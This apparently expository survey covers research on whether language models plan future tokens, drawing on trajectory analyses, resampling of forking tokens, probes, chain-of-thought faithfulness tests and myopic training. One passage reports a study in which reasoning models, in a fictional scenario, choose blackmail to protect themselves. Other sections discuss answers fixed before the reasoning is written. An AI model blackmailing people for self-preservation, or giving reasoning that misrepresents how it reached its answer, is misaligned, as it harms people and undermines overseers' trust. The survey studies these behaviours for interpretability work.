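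As a further control, Barenholtz added the length of the latest step to the statistical model. With GPT-2, longer steps went with faster reading, while larger extrapolation errors went with slower reading, which suggests that direction matters separately from distance. With Pythia, the two effects had the same sign, so the separation may be specific to GPT-2.

The evidence for the three-word window is mixed. Barenholtz also tested "garden-path" sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", where the last word forces the reader to reinterpret the rest. At layer 6, a three-word window improved the predictions, a five-word window did not, and a seven-word window improved them most. At the last layer, a five-word window did better still. Barenholtz suggests that three words may roughly match how far ahead people plan their speech, but these results do not point to three words in particular.

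Barenholtz also measured how well the fitted direction matches the next steps, using the absolute value of the cosine. At layer 6, it was 0.44 for the step to the current word, 0.10 for the step after that, and about 0.08 further on. The baseline was 0.029, the average for random directions in 768 dimensions. This baseline is too low for the current step, because the fitted line and the step share the state $h_{t-1}$. Independent states would give about 0.50, with the step pointing against the fitted direction, but the absolute value hides the sign. Later steps share no state with the fitted line, so 0.10 is the more meaningful figure. Barenholtz too concludes that the direction at this layer is lost after a single word.

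Calculating the extrapolation error at a word requires that word's hidden state, so the error can only be measured on text that already exists. The predicted state $\hat h_t$ could serve as a forecast, but Barenholtz did not decode it, and a direction that fades within a word would not support a forecast of the next sentence. Barenholtz also does not claim that the model relies on its trajectory. In this account, the continuity comes from human writing, and the model computes each position afresh from the full context.

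### Curvature and the next token

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) relates the shape of a path to what comes next. It builds on a 2023 result by Hosseini and Fedorenko, who found that paths along a sentence turn about as sharply as chance would predict in the early layers and become straighter towards the middle of the model, especially for predictable text. Because a straighter path should be easier to extend, King and colleagues expected the model to be more certain of its next token when the path leading up to it was straight.

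In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, they averaged the last three turns of the path and compared the result with the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. Sharper turns went with higher entropy, but the correlation reached only about 0.15, or about 2% of the variation. It was strongest around the layers where the paths were straightest. In copies of Pythia saved early in training, the correlation was weak. It rose sharply about 0.7% of the way through training, as the paths began to straighten, so the correlation comes from learning rather than the architecture.

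The researchers also intervened at a middle layer, moving one state by a fifth of the length of the local step and recording the change in curvature and entropy. They repeated this 300 times for each token. Increases in curvature reliably came with increases in entropy when they moved the state along the directions of that text's recent steps. The two changes had no reliable relationship when they moved it in random directions or along the directions in which states vary most overall.

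This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not isolate the effect of the angle. Moving a state along its recent steps also changes how much it resembles the states of the last few words, and that resemblance could affect the prediction directly. In another experiment, King and colleagues trained small models with a penalty on curvature. These models made slightly more certain next-token predictions than models trained normally, and predicted text about as well.

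Entropy measures uncertainty about only the next token, which is why Pochinkov had rejected it as a measure of how open the rest of a text is. King and colleagues did not test whether curvature predicts a change of subject or the content of the next sentence.

### From the prompt to the end of the response

More ambitiously, Anderson tried to predict the last state of a response, $h_T$, from its beginning. The best predictor used the state at the end of the prompt and the first step, $h_1 - h_0$. A second small network then converted the predicted state into the first token of the model's final answer. On legal classification tasks with the smaller Llama model, this method predicted that token correctly for 63.6% of unseen responses, about ten percentage points above the baselines.

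Here the prediction does concern text the model has not yet written, sometimes hundreds of tokens ahead. But the method skips the middle of the path. It amounts to a probe on the first two states with an extra stage in between, much like the probes Dong and colleagues trained to predict multiple-choice answers. It also lacks the same baseline, a text classifier, although the wording of a legal case may well reveal its category. Anderson instead compared the accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer token.

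Anderson's main claims are about the effect of model size. From the small model to the large one, the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variation fell from 501 to 274 for law, stayed at 501 for maths and hardly changed for science. Anderson calls the fall "crystallization" and suggests that the larger model has compressed legal reasoning into a few standard routes.

However, the calculation uses only $h_0$, so it describes how the models represent a set of prompts before they have written any reasoning. The same is true of the clustering scores, from which Anderson infers that the larger model has separate strategies for programming. The number of prompts also affects the result, because the programming benchmark has 164 problems and its states can therefore vary in at most 163 directions around their average. Law in the small model and maths in both models all have a value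 of exactly 501, although the large model's states are twice as wide. This looks more like a limit in the software than a property of the models.

One of Anderson's measures, alignment, does use the end of the response. It is the average cosine between each response's displacement, $h_T - h_0$, and the average displacement of all responses on that subject. For law, it rose from 0.72 in the small model to 0.94 in the large one. Token identity could explain much of this. The chat template ends every prompt with the same token, and every finished response ends with the same end marker, so many of the displacements run from one fixed token to another. If the larger model finished within the 512-token limit more often, its alignment would be higher even if its reasoning were no more uniform.

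### Regular shapes with other causes

A component that all hidden states share can make unrelated states look alike. For example, the vectors (10,1) and (10,−1) differ from their average in opposite directions, but their cosine similarity is 0.98 because the shared 10 dominates both. A similarity threshold for dividing a text into sections has to account for this. Subtracting the average state solves the problem, and a constant component also cancels in the steps from one state to the next.

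However, a few directions in which the states vary strongly do not cancel. At GPT-2's last layer, Barenholtz's match between the fitted direction and later steps was 0.54 at one, two and three words ahead. A real drift should weaken with distance, so the constant value suggests that most steps at this layer lie along the same few directions, whichever words are involved. This would also make it hard to judge the 74.7% similarity Anderson reports between predicted and actual final states, since a predictor that always gave the average final state might also score well.

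Plots of trajectories usually show only two or three dimensions, and a path can look quite different in the dimensions left out. Suppose the three points in the earlier example have a third coordinate, making them (0,0,0), (1,0,5) and (1,1,0). A plot of the first two coordinates still shows a short path with a right-angled turn, but the full path is 10.2 units long, has a straightness of 0.14 and turns 164°, almost doubling back on itself. Sarfati and colleagues drew their bundles in three dimensions but needed about 256 to preserve most of the model's predictions, so even an accurate plot may omit most of what determines the next token.

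Low dimension is not remarkable by itself either, because a path of 100 states can span at most 99 dimensions, however many dimensions each state has. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) reports that reasoning paths collapse onto low-dimensional manifolds in every model tested, and presents this as a general property of reasoning. Showing that the collapse is specific to reasoning would require comparing these paths with paths from equally long texts that involve no reasoning.

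Shuffled text and untrained models provide the most useful comparisons. Shuffling the states of a path removes only their sequence and keeps the tokens and shared directions, so a measure that hardly changes is not measuring the sequence. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) requires a check of this kind before concluding that states form clusters. It also describes its manifold and attractors (regions that paths tend to approach) as constructs that are inferred from how the paths behave and cannot be derived from the model's weights. Anderson reports no shuffled or untrained comparison, and Barenholtz compares the directions only with random vectors.

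Testing for planning would also require using the shape of a path up to some token to predict a property of the text a paragraph later, then comparing those predictions with those of a probe on the latest state and a classifier that uses only the words so far. If the path did no better than the latest state, its shape would add nothing to ordinary probing. Anderson, Barenholtz, and King and colleagues did not run this test.

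## When the course of a long response is settled

Researchers can learn little from the shape of a path about when a response becomes certain to end a particular way. They can measure this directly, without hidden states, by stopping the model partway through a response, having it finish the text many times, and counting how often each ending occurs. Pochinkov hoped a predictor would replace this slow method, so its results can also be used to check predictors.

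### Resampling

The method is called resampling. The researcher cuts a response, the base path, at some token, has the model continue from there many times at a temperature above zero, and sorts the continuations by outcome, such as the final answer. Repeating this at every token shows how the distribution of outcomes changes as the text gets longer. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) used similar sampling on sentences whose opening words have more than one grammatical reading. It took the share of completions that fitted a reading as a measure of the probability the model gave that reading.

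Suppose a model is answering a question that has two possible answers, A and B. Of 100 continuations that start just before a certain token, 52 reach A, compared with 94 of 100 that start just after it. The answer was open before the token and is nearly settled after it, so the token marks a fork.

The share before a token is the average of the shares after each possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If the token in the example had a probability of 50%, the alternatives must lead to A only about 10% of the time, because the average of 94 and 10 is 52. So whenever a token moves the response towards one answer, at least one other possible token would have moved it away from that answer.

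Counting a limited number of continuations introduces error. If the true share is $p$ and there are $n$ continuations, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 5 percentage points for the 52 and 2.4 for the 94. A gap of 42 points is far too large to be chance, but a gap of 5 or 10 points could easily be. In a response of 200 tokens where the true share stays at 50% throughout, the largest apparent jump from one token to the next would probably be around 20 points. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations, and each of them may run to hundreds of tokens.

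Whether a response counts as settled also depends on the temperature. At temperature zero, every response would count as settled from the start. Above zero, resampling measures how much the remaining random draws can still change the outcome. The sampling program makes these draws outside the network, so before a draw happens, a hidden state can contain at best the probabilities of its possible results.

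### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied resampling to every token of a response. For each question, they took one response from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At each position $t$, they considered up to ten possible tokens $w$ with a probability of at least 5%, inserted each one in turn, and drew 30 continuations. A second language model extracted the final answers. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of answers after token $w$, the distribution at position $t$ is

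$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. They then reduced each $o_t$ to its distance from the distribution at the start and used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in this distance. A single response required about a million tokens, at a cost of about $2, so they analysed only 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Responses with an abrupt change | Average survival |
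|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | answer yes or no to a simple symbolic puzzle | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | choose the answer to an algebra problem | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | solve a maths word problem | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

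Survival is the estimated chance that the model writes the whole response without drawing a token that would greatly change the distribution of answers. With two possible answers, the threshold for such a change is a shift of about 42 percentage points. In CoinFlip, the base paths had no abrupt changes, yet average survival was only 0.20. Unlikely tokens could still have changed the answer, and these small risks add up over a whole response.

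Some of these shifts may be noise. With 30 continuations, the standard error can reach 9 percentage points. Bigelow and colleagues' formula also weights each continuation by its probability, even though likely continuations already appear more often in the sample. If the formula is applied as written, a few of the 30 continuations can dominate an estimate.

Some forks are easy to understand. One HotpotQA question depends on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most common outcome until token 34, where the response named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. From then on, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Other forks are harder to explain. In a GSM8K problem about electricity use, the correct answer, 21, was the most common at the start. Later, the most common answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket for an unnecessary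 remark and $504 if it wrote "by" instead.

In three of the tasks, many abrupt changes came near the end. The answer to one physics question stayed open until the model wrote the "9" of "9.8". The "9" had a probability of 54%, compared with 29% for "8". The formula in the preceding sentence gives 8.9, which was also one of the options.

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that language models may decide what to say as they go along. A person who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but says "hole" by mistake, would not change the story to fit, whereas a language model might. Forks are evidence against a firm decision that would survive an unlucky choice of word. But they are compatible with a model that has prepared both stories and uses the next word to choose between them, and equally with one that has prepared neither and continues from whichever word it reads. Resampling locates the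 point where outcomes diverge, but it cannot show whether the model represents the alternatives, because both kinds of model would diverge there.

A steady distribution is also ambiguous. If all 100 continuations of "What is 7 times 8? Let me think" reach 56, the model may already have computed 56, or it may compute it later in every continuation.

### Predicting the outcomes from hidden states

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could recover the outcome distribution without a million tokens of sampling. They resampled the responses of Llama-3.2 3B Instruct to ten AQuA questions, then trained linear probes to predict $o_t$ from the hidden state at token $t$. They measured the error as KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows the more they differ.

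They also trained the same kind of probe on the hidden states of another model, Gemma-2 2B, as it read Llama's text. The work on response length lacked this baseline.

| Source of the prediction | Error (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| All probability on the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Gemma's hidden states, layer 8 | 0.19 |
| Llama's hidden states, layer 8 | 0.11 |

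The probe predicted better from Llama's own states, but with Gemma's states it still achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement over always guessing the most common answer. Most of the information the probe uses can therefore be inferred from the text. The remaining gap suggests that Llama's states contain extra information about what it will do, though Llama is also the larger model and might represent the text in more detail.

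The test also makes prediction fairly easy, because the researchers held out token positions rather than whole questions. The distribution often stays almost constant for dozens of tokens, so a probe that can detect roughly where a token falls in the text can copy the values of its neighbours. Testing on unseen questions would rule this out. Even then, the probe would predict only how often each answer occurs, and a state might support this prediction without representing how the text would reach those answers. Synthetic tasks, where researchers know all the branches in advance, offer a cleaner test.

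In their other experiment, Zur and colleagues steered the model towards a chosen answer. They collected 500 responses that ended in that answer and 500 that did not, and computed the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. From a given token onward, they added this vector to the hidden state at each token and drew ten continuations. In one example, the question was whether a bookseller made a profit or a loss, and the response went wrong at token 114, "loss". Steering towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, worked fairly well up to that token and hardly at all afterwards.

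Across the tokens of this response, the success of steering correlated with how likely the correct answer already was (0.57, or 0.64 averaged over four examples). The researchers conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. But after token 114 the response includes a statement that the model is calculating a loss, and steering doesn't change those words. Even a model with no internal commitment would therefore have difficulty getting from there to a profit. The sample is also small, with four questions selected because the model gave its most common answer only 40% to 60% of the time.

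Resampling would also help explain earlier results. For example, Dong and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate midway through a response, and resampling would show whether the outcome was really less certain there.

### Sentences that change the answer

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so resampling at every token takes too much compute. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled at the start of each sentence. They used DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, and ten problems from the MATH dataset that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect response. The 20 responses averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations per sentence would come to nearly 290,000 in total.

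They compared two measures of a sentence's importance. For the first, they interrupted the model before and after the sentence, made it give an answer immediately, and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. For the second, they let the model reason to the end, either with sentence $S_i$ in place or with a newly sampled sentence $T_i$ instead. They kept only replacements that differed in meaning from the original:

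$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence and $A'$ the answer with a replacement.

When the model was forced to answer before finishing its reasoning, its answers changed most after calculations. But when it could finish, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that begin with "Wait". A calculation may be necessary for the answer but inevitable once the model has chosen a method. The pattern was similar in a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

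One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three binary digits (110) and each of the other four 6s needs four. Counting four for every 6 gives 20, which is wrong. In one response, the model starts towards 20, and the chance of a correct final answer falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rises sharply. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 does not show this rise, because the model has not done the conversion yet. A response can therefore be likely to end with 19 at a point where the model, if interrupted, would answer 20.

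Sentences like these are plans in the model's own text. In a problem about page numbers, a sentence that proposed counting the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 39 percentage points. Because the plan is in the text, later positions can retrieve it through attention, so the model doesn't need a separate hidden plan. Bogdan and colleagues found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, especially plans, doubts and checks. When they switched off the 512 most focused of the model's 1,920 heads, accuracy fell from 64% to 28%. It fell to 37% when they switched off mostly other heads in the same layers.

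After a sentence is replaced, the model may state the same idea again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. It tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail someone to protect itself. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four resamplings and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Statements of a plan had a larger effect when the idea was gone completely. An idea that keeps coming back probably follows from the earlier text, so the course may have been settled before the sentence that first states it.

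They also found that sentences written by people or taken from another response had little effect on the model's decision when inserted into its reasoning. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects. Tests that insert artificial text may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning matters.

The course of a response is sometimes settled gradually rather than at a single point. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B 40 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each question, they selected a response that followed the hint without mentioning it, copied its first few sentences into a prompt with no hint, and had the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually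 gradual, not caused by any single sentence. The reasoning contained many small choices, each slightly biased toward that answer.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) use "Think-to-Talk" for cases where a model reaches its answer before writing any reasoning, and "Talk-to-Think" for cases where it reaches the answer while writing the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* describes an early way to tell the two apart by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it and seeing whether the answer changes. It found that models relied on their reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

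*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combined such tests with probes. It used five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models and four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible. The probe used the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning. Its direction was the difference between the average states for responses that ended in "yes" and those that ended in "no".

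The table gives the range across the five models. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. The other columns show how often a correct answer changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with "..." or with an altered version that implied the opposite answer.

| Task | Probe's AUC | Answer changed, no reasoning | Answer changed, wrong reasoning |
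|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On the anachronisms task, the probe predicts the final answer almost perfectly and the model rarely needs its reasoning, but wrong reasoning still changes the answer more than half the time. So an answer can be available early without being final. Social acceptability is the only task where the answer is nearly fixed from the start.

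The results for logical deduction show that the tests measure different things. The probe does worst on this task, which Cox and colleagues attribute to the model working out the answer during its reasoning. But removing the reasoning rarely changes a correct answer here either. The model can apparently work out many of these answers after the "...", when it has to give one. So a model that doesn't need its reasoning may still not have decided on an answer before it has to give one.

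A near-perfect AUC is also less impressive on questions with obvious clues. One anachronism question has a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. The models usually answer such questions correctly, so a probe that detects whether something in the sentence is impossible will also predict the model's answer. Cox and colleagues accept a version of this explanation, since they think the probe finds general concepts such as "impossible", which determine the answer in context, rather than a record of the answer. They report no classifier based on the words of the question.

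Next, they added the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. For every model and task, this changed correct answers more often than adding random directions of the same size did. Sometimes the reasoning changed too, as in a response about sport where the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. In other responses, the premises stayed true and only the conclusion changed. For example, one model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then answered that they are not.

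These cases show that the direction can influence both the reasoning and the answer, but not that the model had committed to an answer at the colon. The steering begins after the colon, so it does not change the state that the probe used. It also continues through the answer, so it may push the model directly towards "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and leave open whether they altered a prior commitment. They also argue that coherent but false reasoning shows the steering did not simply damage the model. However, in a random sample of 200 steered responses, the language model judge put 108 in a category with both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow.

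*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports that, at the separator after each option, models from three families record how correct that option seems, so a decision need not be stored at the colon.

#### Models trained to reason

Cox and colleagues' results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The probe's AUC was well below its AUC on the other models for every task except anachronisms, where it exceeded 0.9. Even on that task, steering had a negligible effect. Cox and colleagues suggest that this model depends more on the reasoning it writes, possibly because of its training.

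How early the answer can be predicted also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes on DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, could predict its final answers to general-knowledge questions well above the chance level of 28% while the model was still reading the question. For graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable much more gradually. This is consistent with the model having to work out the answer, but the researchers trained the probes on the easier questions, which may have made them less sensitive on the harder ones.

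*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the commitment boundary, the step in the reasoning where the answer settles. Finding it directly requires cutting the reasoning after every step and asking for an answer each time, so the researchers trained a probe to detect it in a single pass. Stopping the reasoning where the probe detected the boundary worked better than cutting every response at a fixed percentage of its length, which makes the probe useful for saving computing power. However, the boundary describes only one response. A model may keep the same answer from step 5 onwards in that response but revise it in other continuations from step 5. Only resampling from that step would show how often this happens.

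*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) provides some causal evidence by removing the direction of the answer token from the hidden states at four depths. The effect was greatest for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a task called ProsQA, where the removal changed whether the response was correct in 55% of cases, with the largest effect in late layers. The models evidently use this direction. But they would need it to write the answer whether they had chosen that answer before the reasoning or had only just worked it out, so the result does not show when they chose it.

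## Controlled training and synthetic tasks

Most of the experiments so far use ordinary text and models that are already trained, so nobody knows in advance what plan a model should have or how much its training rewarded planning. Researchers who train small models can control both. They can build a task with a known best strategy and check whether the model learns it. They can also change the training so that a model gains nothing by preparing for later tokens, and measure how much worse it then performs.

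### Training without feedback from later tokens

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) names two reasons why a hidden state might contain information about later text. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that is useful only later, possibly making its prediction of the next token worse. *Breadcrumbs* are features that the model computes to predict the next token and that also happen to help later. A model that adds up a list of prices before anyone asks for the total is pre-caching. A feature that represents baking is a breadcrumb if the model computes it after "sponge cake" to predict "recipe" and it also helps to predict "flour" ten words later.

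A probe could find the later information in either case, so the researchers changed the training instead. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, let $\theta$ be the model's weights, and let $\theta_i$ be the same weights as the model uses them at position $i$. Training follows the gradient, which shows how small changes to the weights would change the total loss:

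$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{j} \ell_j = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j = i$ train the computation at each position to improve that position's own prediction. The terms with $j > i$ train it to improve predictions at later positions, and only these terms reward pre-caching. *Myopic training* leaves out the $j > i$ terms. The model can still use attention to read the states at earlier positions, but training treats those states as fixed numbers. An error at position 20 therefore provides no signal about what the model should have computed at position 10.

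A myopic model can produce and use breadcrumbs, but its training does not reward pre-caching. Wu and colleagues define the *myopia gap* as the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one. If the gap is small, a model can perform almost as well with breadcrumbs alone.

#### A task that requires preparation

To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, they built a task where the model reads two numbers at every position. The number $x_n$ is random, and $z_n$ is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The model has to output

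$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sin(10x_{n-1}) + \dots + \sin(10x_{n-10}) & \text{if } z_n = 1, \\ x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0. \end{cases}$$

The value $\sin(10x_n)$ does not affect $y_n$. But if the model computes it at position $n$ anyway, later positions only have to add up ten already computed sines. Otherwise, a later position has to compute all ten at once, which is very hard for a small two-layer network.

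The table gives the loss for four values of $p$, the probability that the sum is needed. The researchers divided each loss by $p$ to make the columns comparable. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary models solved the task, while the myopic ones did barely better than always outputting zero. At $p = 0.01$, the ordinary model still learnt to compute the sine values, even though about 90% of them are never needed, because the chance that none of the next ten positions requires the sum is $0.99^{10}$.

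Linear probes recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ from the state after the first layer. Unlike in most probing experiments, the probe could not have computed this value from the input. The sine varies so quickly that it has practically no linear relationship with $x_n$, so the model must have computed it.

The result shows that a model can pre-cache information for later predictions without having a plan, in the sense of choosing a later word in advance. At position $n$, the model has no information about whether the next $z$ will be 1 or what the next $x$ will be, yet it stores part of an answer that may never be needed.

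#### The gap on ordinary text

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of up to 64 tokens from the MS MARCO dataset. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which means the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13% more probability (as a geometric average). Removing all information from earlier positions raised the loss to 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, even though its training did not reward preparation.

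They also measured how much worse the ordinary model predicts the next token because it prepares for later ones. They trained another model to read the ordinary model's stored states while using its own computation only for the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. On a long text from PG-19, a collection of books, the myopic GPT-2 did better than the ordinary one at the start of a sequence, where there is little earlier computation to benefit from, but soon fell behind. The ordinary model evidently does some pre-caching, but in a model of this size most of the useful information about later text consists of breadcrumbs.

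The researchers further trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 10 million sequences from The Pile, using either ordinary or myopic training. From the 70-million-parameter model upwards, the difference in loss between the two methods grew with model size, much as Hanna and Ameisen found stronger planning in larger Qwen-3 models. However, the models had already been through ordinary training, so the larger ones may have had more pre-caching to unlearn, and the extra training may have been too short for them to find the best myopic strategy. The growing difference is good evidence that larger models rely more on pre-caching, but they probably need it less than the difference suggests.

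Ordinary and myopic training differed more clearly on arithmetic than on text. The researchers trained GPT-2 to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padding each number with zeros to either five or ten digits. The padding adds no information, but it gives the model extra positions at which to compute. The ordinary model improved with the longer padding and got 99% of products of two five-digit numbers exactly right. The myopic model's accuracy on the same products fell from 39% to 5%. Predicting a padding zero requires no arithmetic, so myopic training never rewards the model for doing arithmetic at those positions.

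The average over all tokens is an insensitive measure of planning. Most words in a web text need no preparation, so a model could plan every rhyme and barely change the average. The sequences are also too short to show whether a model prepares for the next paragraph.

More fundamentally, a plan for a later word can count as breadcrumbs if it shapes the words before it. In Hanna and Ameisen's sentence about the accountant, information about "accountant" helps the model choose "an" as its next token, so myopic training rewards it. A small myopia gap is therefore not evidence against backward planning, in which a later word helps the model choose the current one.

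### Supplying the correct earlier tokens

Ordinary training lets later losses shape earlier computation, but it may still fail to teach planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, blame *teacher-forcing*, the standard practice of training a model to predict each token of a text from the correct tokens before it rather than from tokens it has produced itself. The model therefore learns to predict the end of a solution with the correct beginning already given.

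Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a model trained with teacher-forcing may never learn a plan in the first place. They distinguish this problem from a more familiar criticism of language models, that small errors accumulate during generation. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. But such a model may have learnt a good plan and merely failed to carry it out. In that case, a program that checks the model's output and backtracks could help.

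They demonstrate this with a puzzle in which several separate paths lead away from a start node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the start and a goal, which is at the end of one path. The model must write the path from the start to the goal. If the paths are 10–7–4–9 and 10–3–8–5, and the goal is 5, the answer is 10, 3, 8, 5. Only the choice of 3 over 7 requires looking ahead. Once the model has written 3, it can find 8 by looking up the connection from 3, without considering the goal.

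Teacher-forcing always supplies the 3 during training, so the model quickly learns to look up the next connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Because the shortcut predicts every later node, the model stops learning about the path as a whole from those nodes. It can then learn to work backwards from the goal only from the first choice.

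Working backwards is hard to learn from one token, because a partly correct method is no better than a guess. If the correct method takes five steps and the model could try ten operations at each, only one of the $10^5$ combinations predicts the first node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this node the indecipherable token.

Researchers trained a transformer from scratch, a transformer already trained on text, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Each model learnt from up to 200,000 path-finding puzzles and was tested on new ones with the same number and length of paths. The models reached perfect accuracy on their training data, but on new puzzles they did no better than choosing a path at random (about 50% with two paths and 20% with five). When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.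 *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) relates this failure to exposure bias, the mismatch between training on correct earlier tokens and generating from the model's own, possibly wrong ones.

Two changes to the training support the explanation. The first trained the models to write the path backwards from the goal, so that every step was a simple look-up. Even models trained from scratch could then solve the puzzle. The second replaced the correct earlier nodes in the input with identical dummy tokens. Most models could then no longer fit even the training data, but on some of the easier puzzles they also learnt to solve new examples. In the largest transformer, accuracy rose first for the later nodes and then for the earlier ones, as expected if the model works backwards. A model that works this way must compute the rest of the path before it can write the first node correctly.

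*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the puzzle as a proposed counterexample to the view that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. The puzzle is much weaker evidence about prose. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on stories might learn to explain a twist from the preceding events without learning to prepare for it. In their example, a man betrays his friend and is later revealed to be a double agent. A model that has read both events can easily write the explanation, so it may never learn that the author needed the explanation in mind when writing the betrayal. They did not test this and acknowledge that it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

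Models may have less trouble with prose than with the puzzle. In the puzzle, the first node is either right or wrong, and a partial solution doesn't help the model choose it. A writer who plans a twist, such as a betrayal, tends to leave hints, and a model that even vaguely expects the twist can predict those hints slightly better. The model can therefore improve its expectations gradually, and each improvement lowers the loss.

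### Measuring shared information with short codes

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) uses similar puzzles to study how far ahead models plan and whether they keep alternative continuations available. To avoid probes, whose accuracy partly reflects what the probe itself can learn, the paper compresses hidden states into short codes and counts how often codes occur together.

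The compression uses a vector-quantised autoencoder, which works in three steps:

1. An encoder network turns a whole block of hidden states into one vector.
2. The program replaces this vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook. The number of that entry is the block's code.
3. A decoder network tries to rebuild the hidden states from the entry, and its errors train all three parts.

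In the main experiments, one code summarises the states at all positions of the prompt, from every layer but the last (or a selection of layers, in the harder puzzle). Another code summarises the last layer's state just before a later token, which determines the probabilities for that token. The researchers then estimate the *mutual information* between the two codes, that is, how much one code reduces uncertainty about the other:

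$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Suppose a story has two equally likely endings, and code 1 always goes with the happy one and code 2 with the sad one. Each of these pairs has probability ½, as does each code and each ending, so each pair contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ (½ × ½)) = ½ bit to the mutual information. The total is one bit, enough to determine which of the two endings occurs. If the code matched the ending only 90% of the time, the mutual information would be about 0.53 bits, and if the two were unrelated it would be zero.

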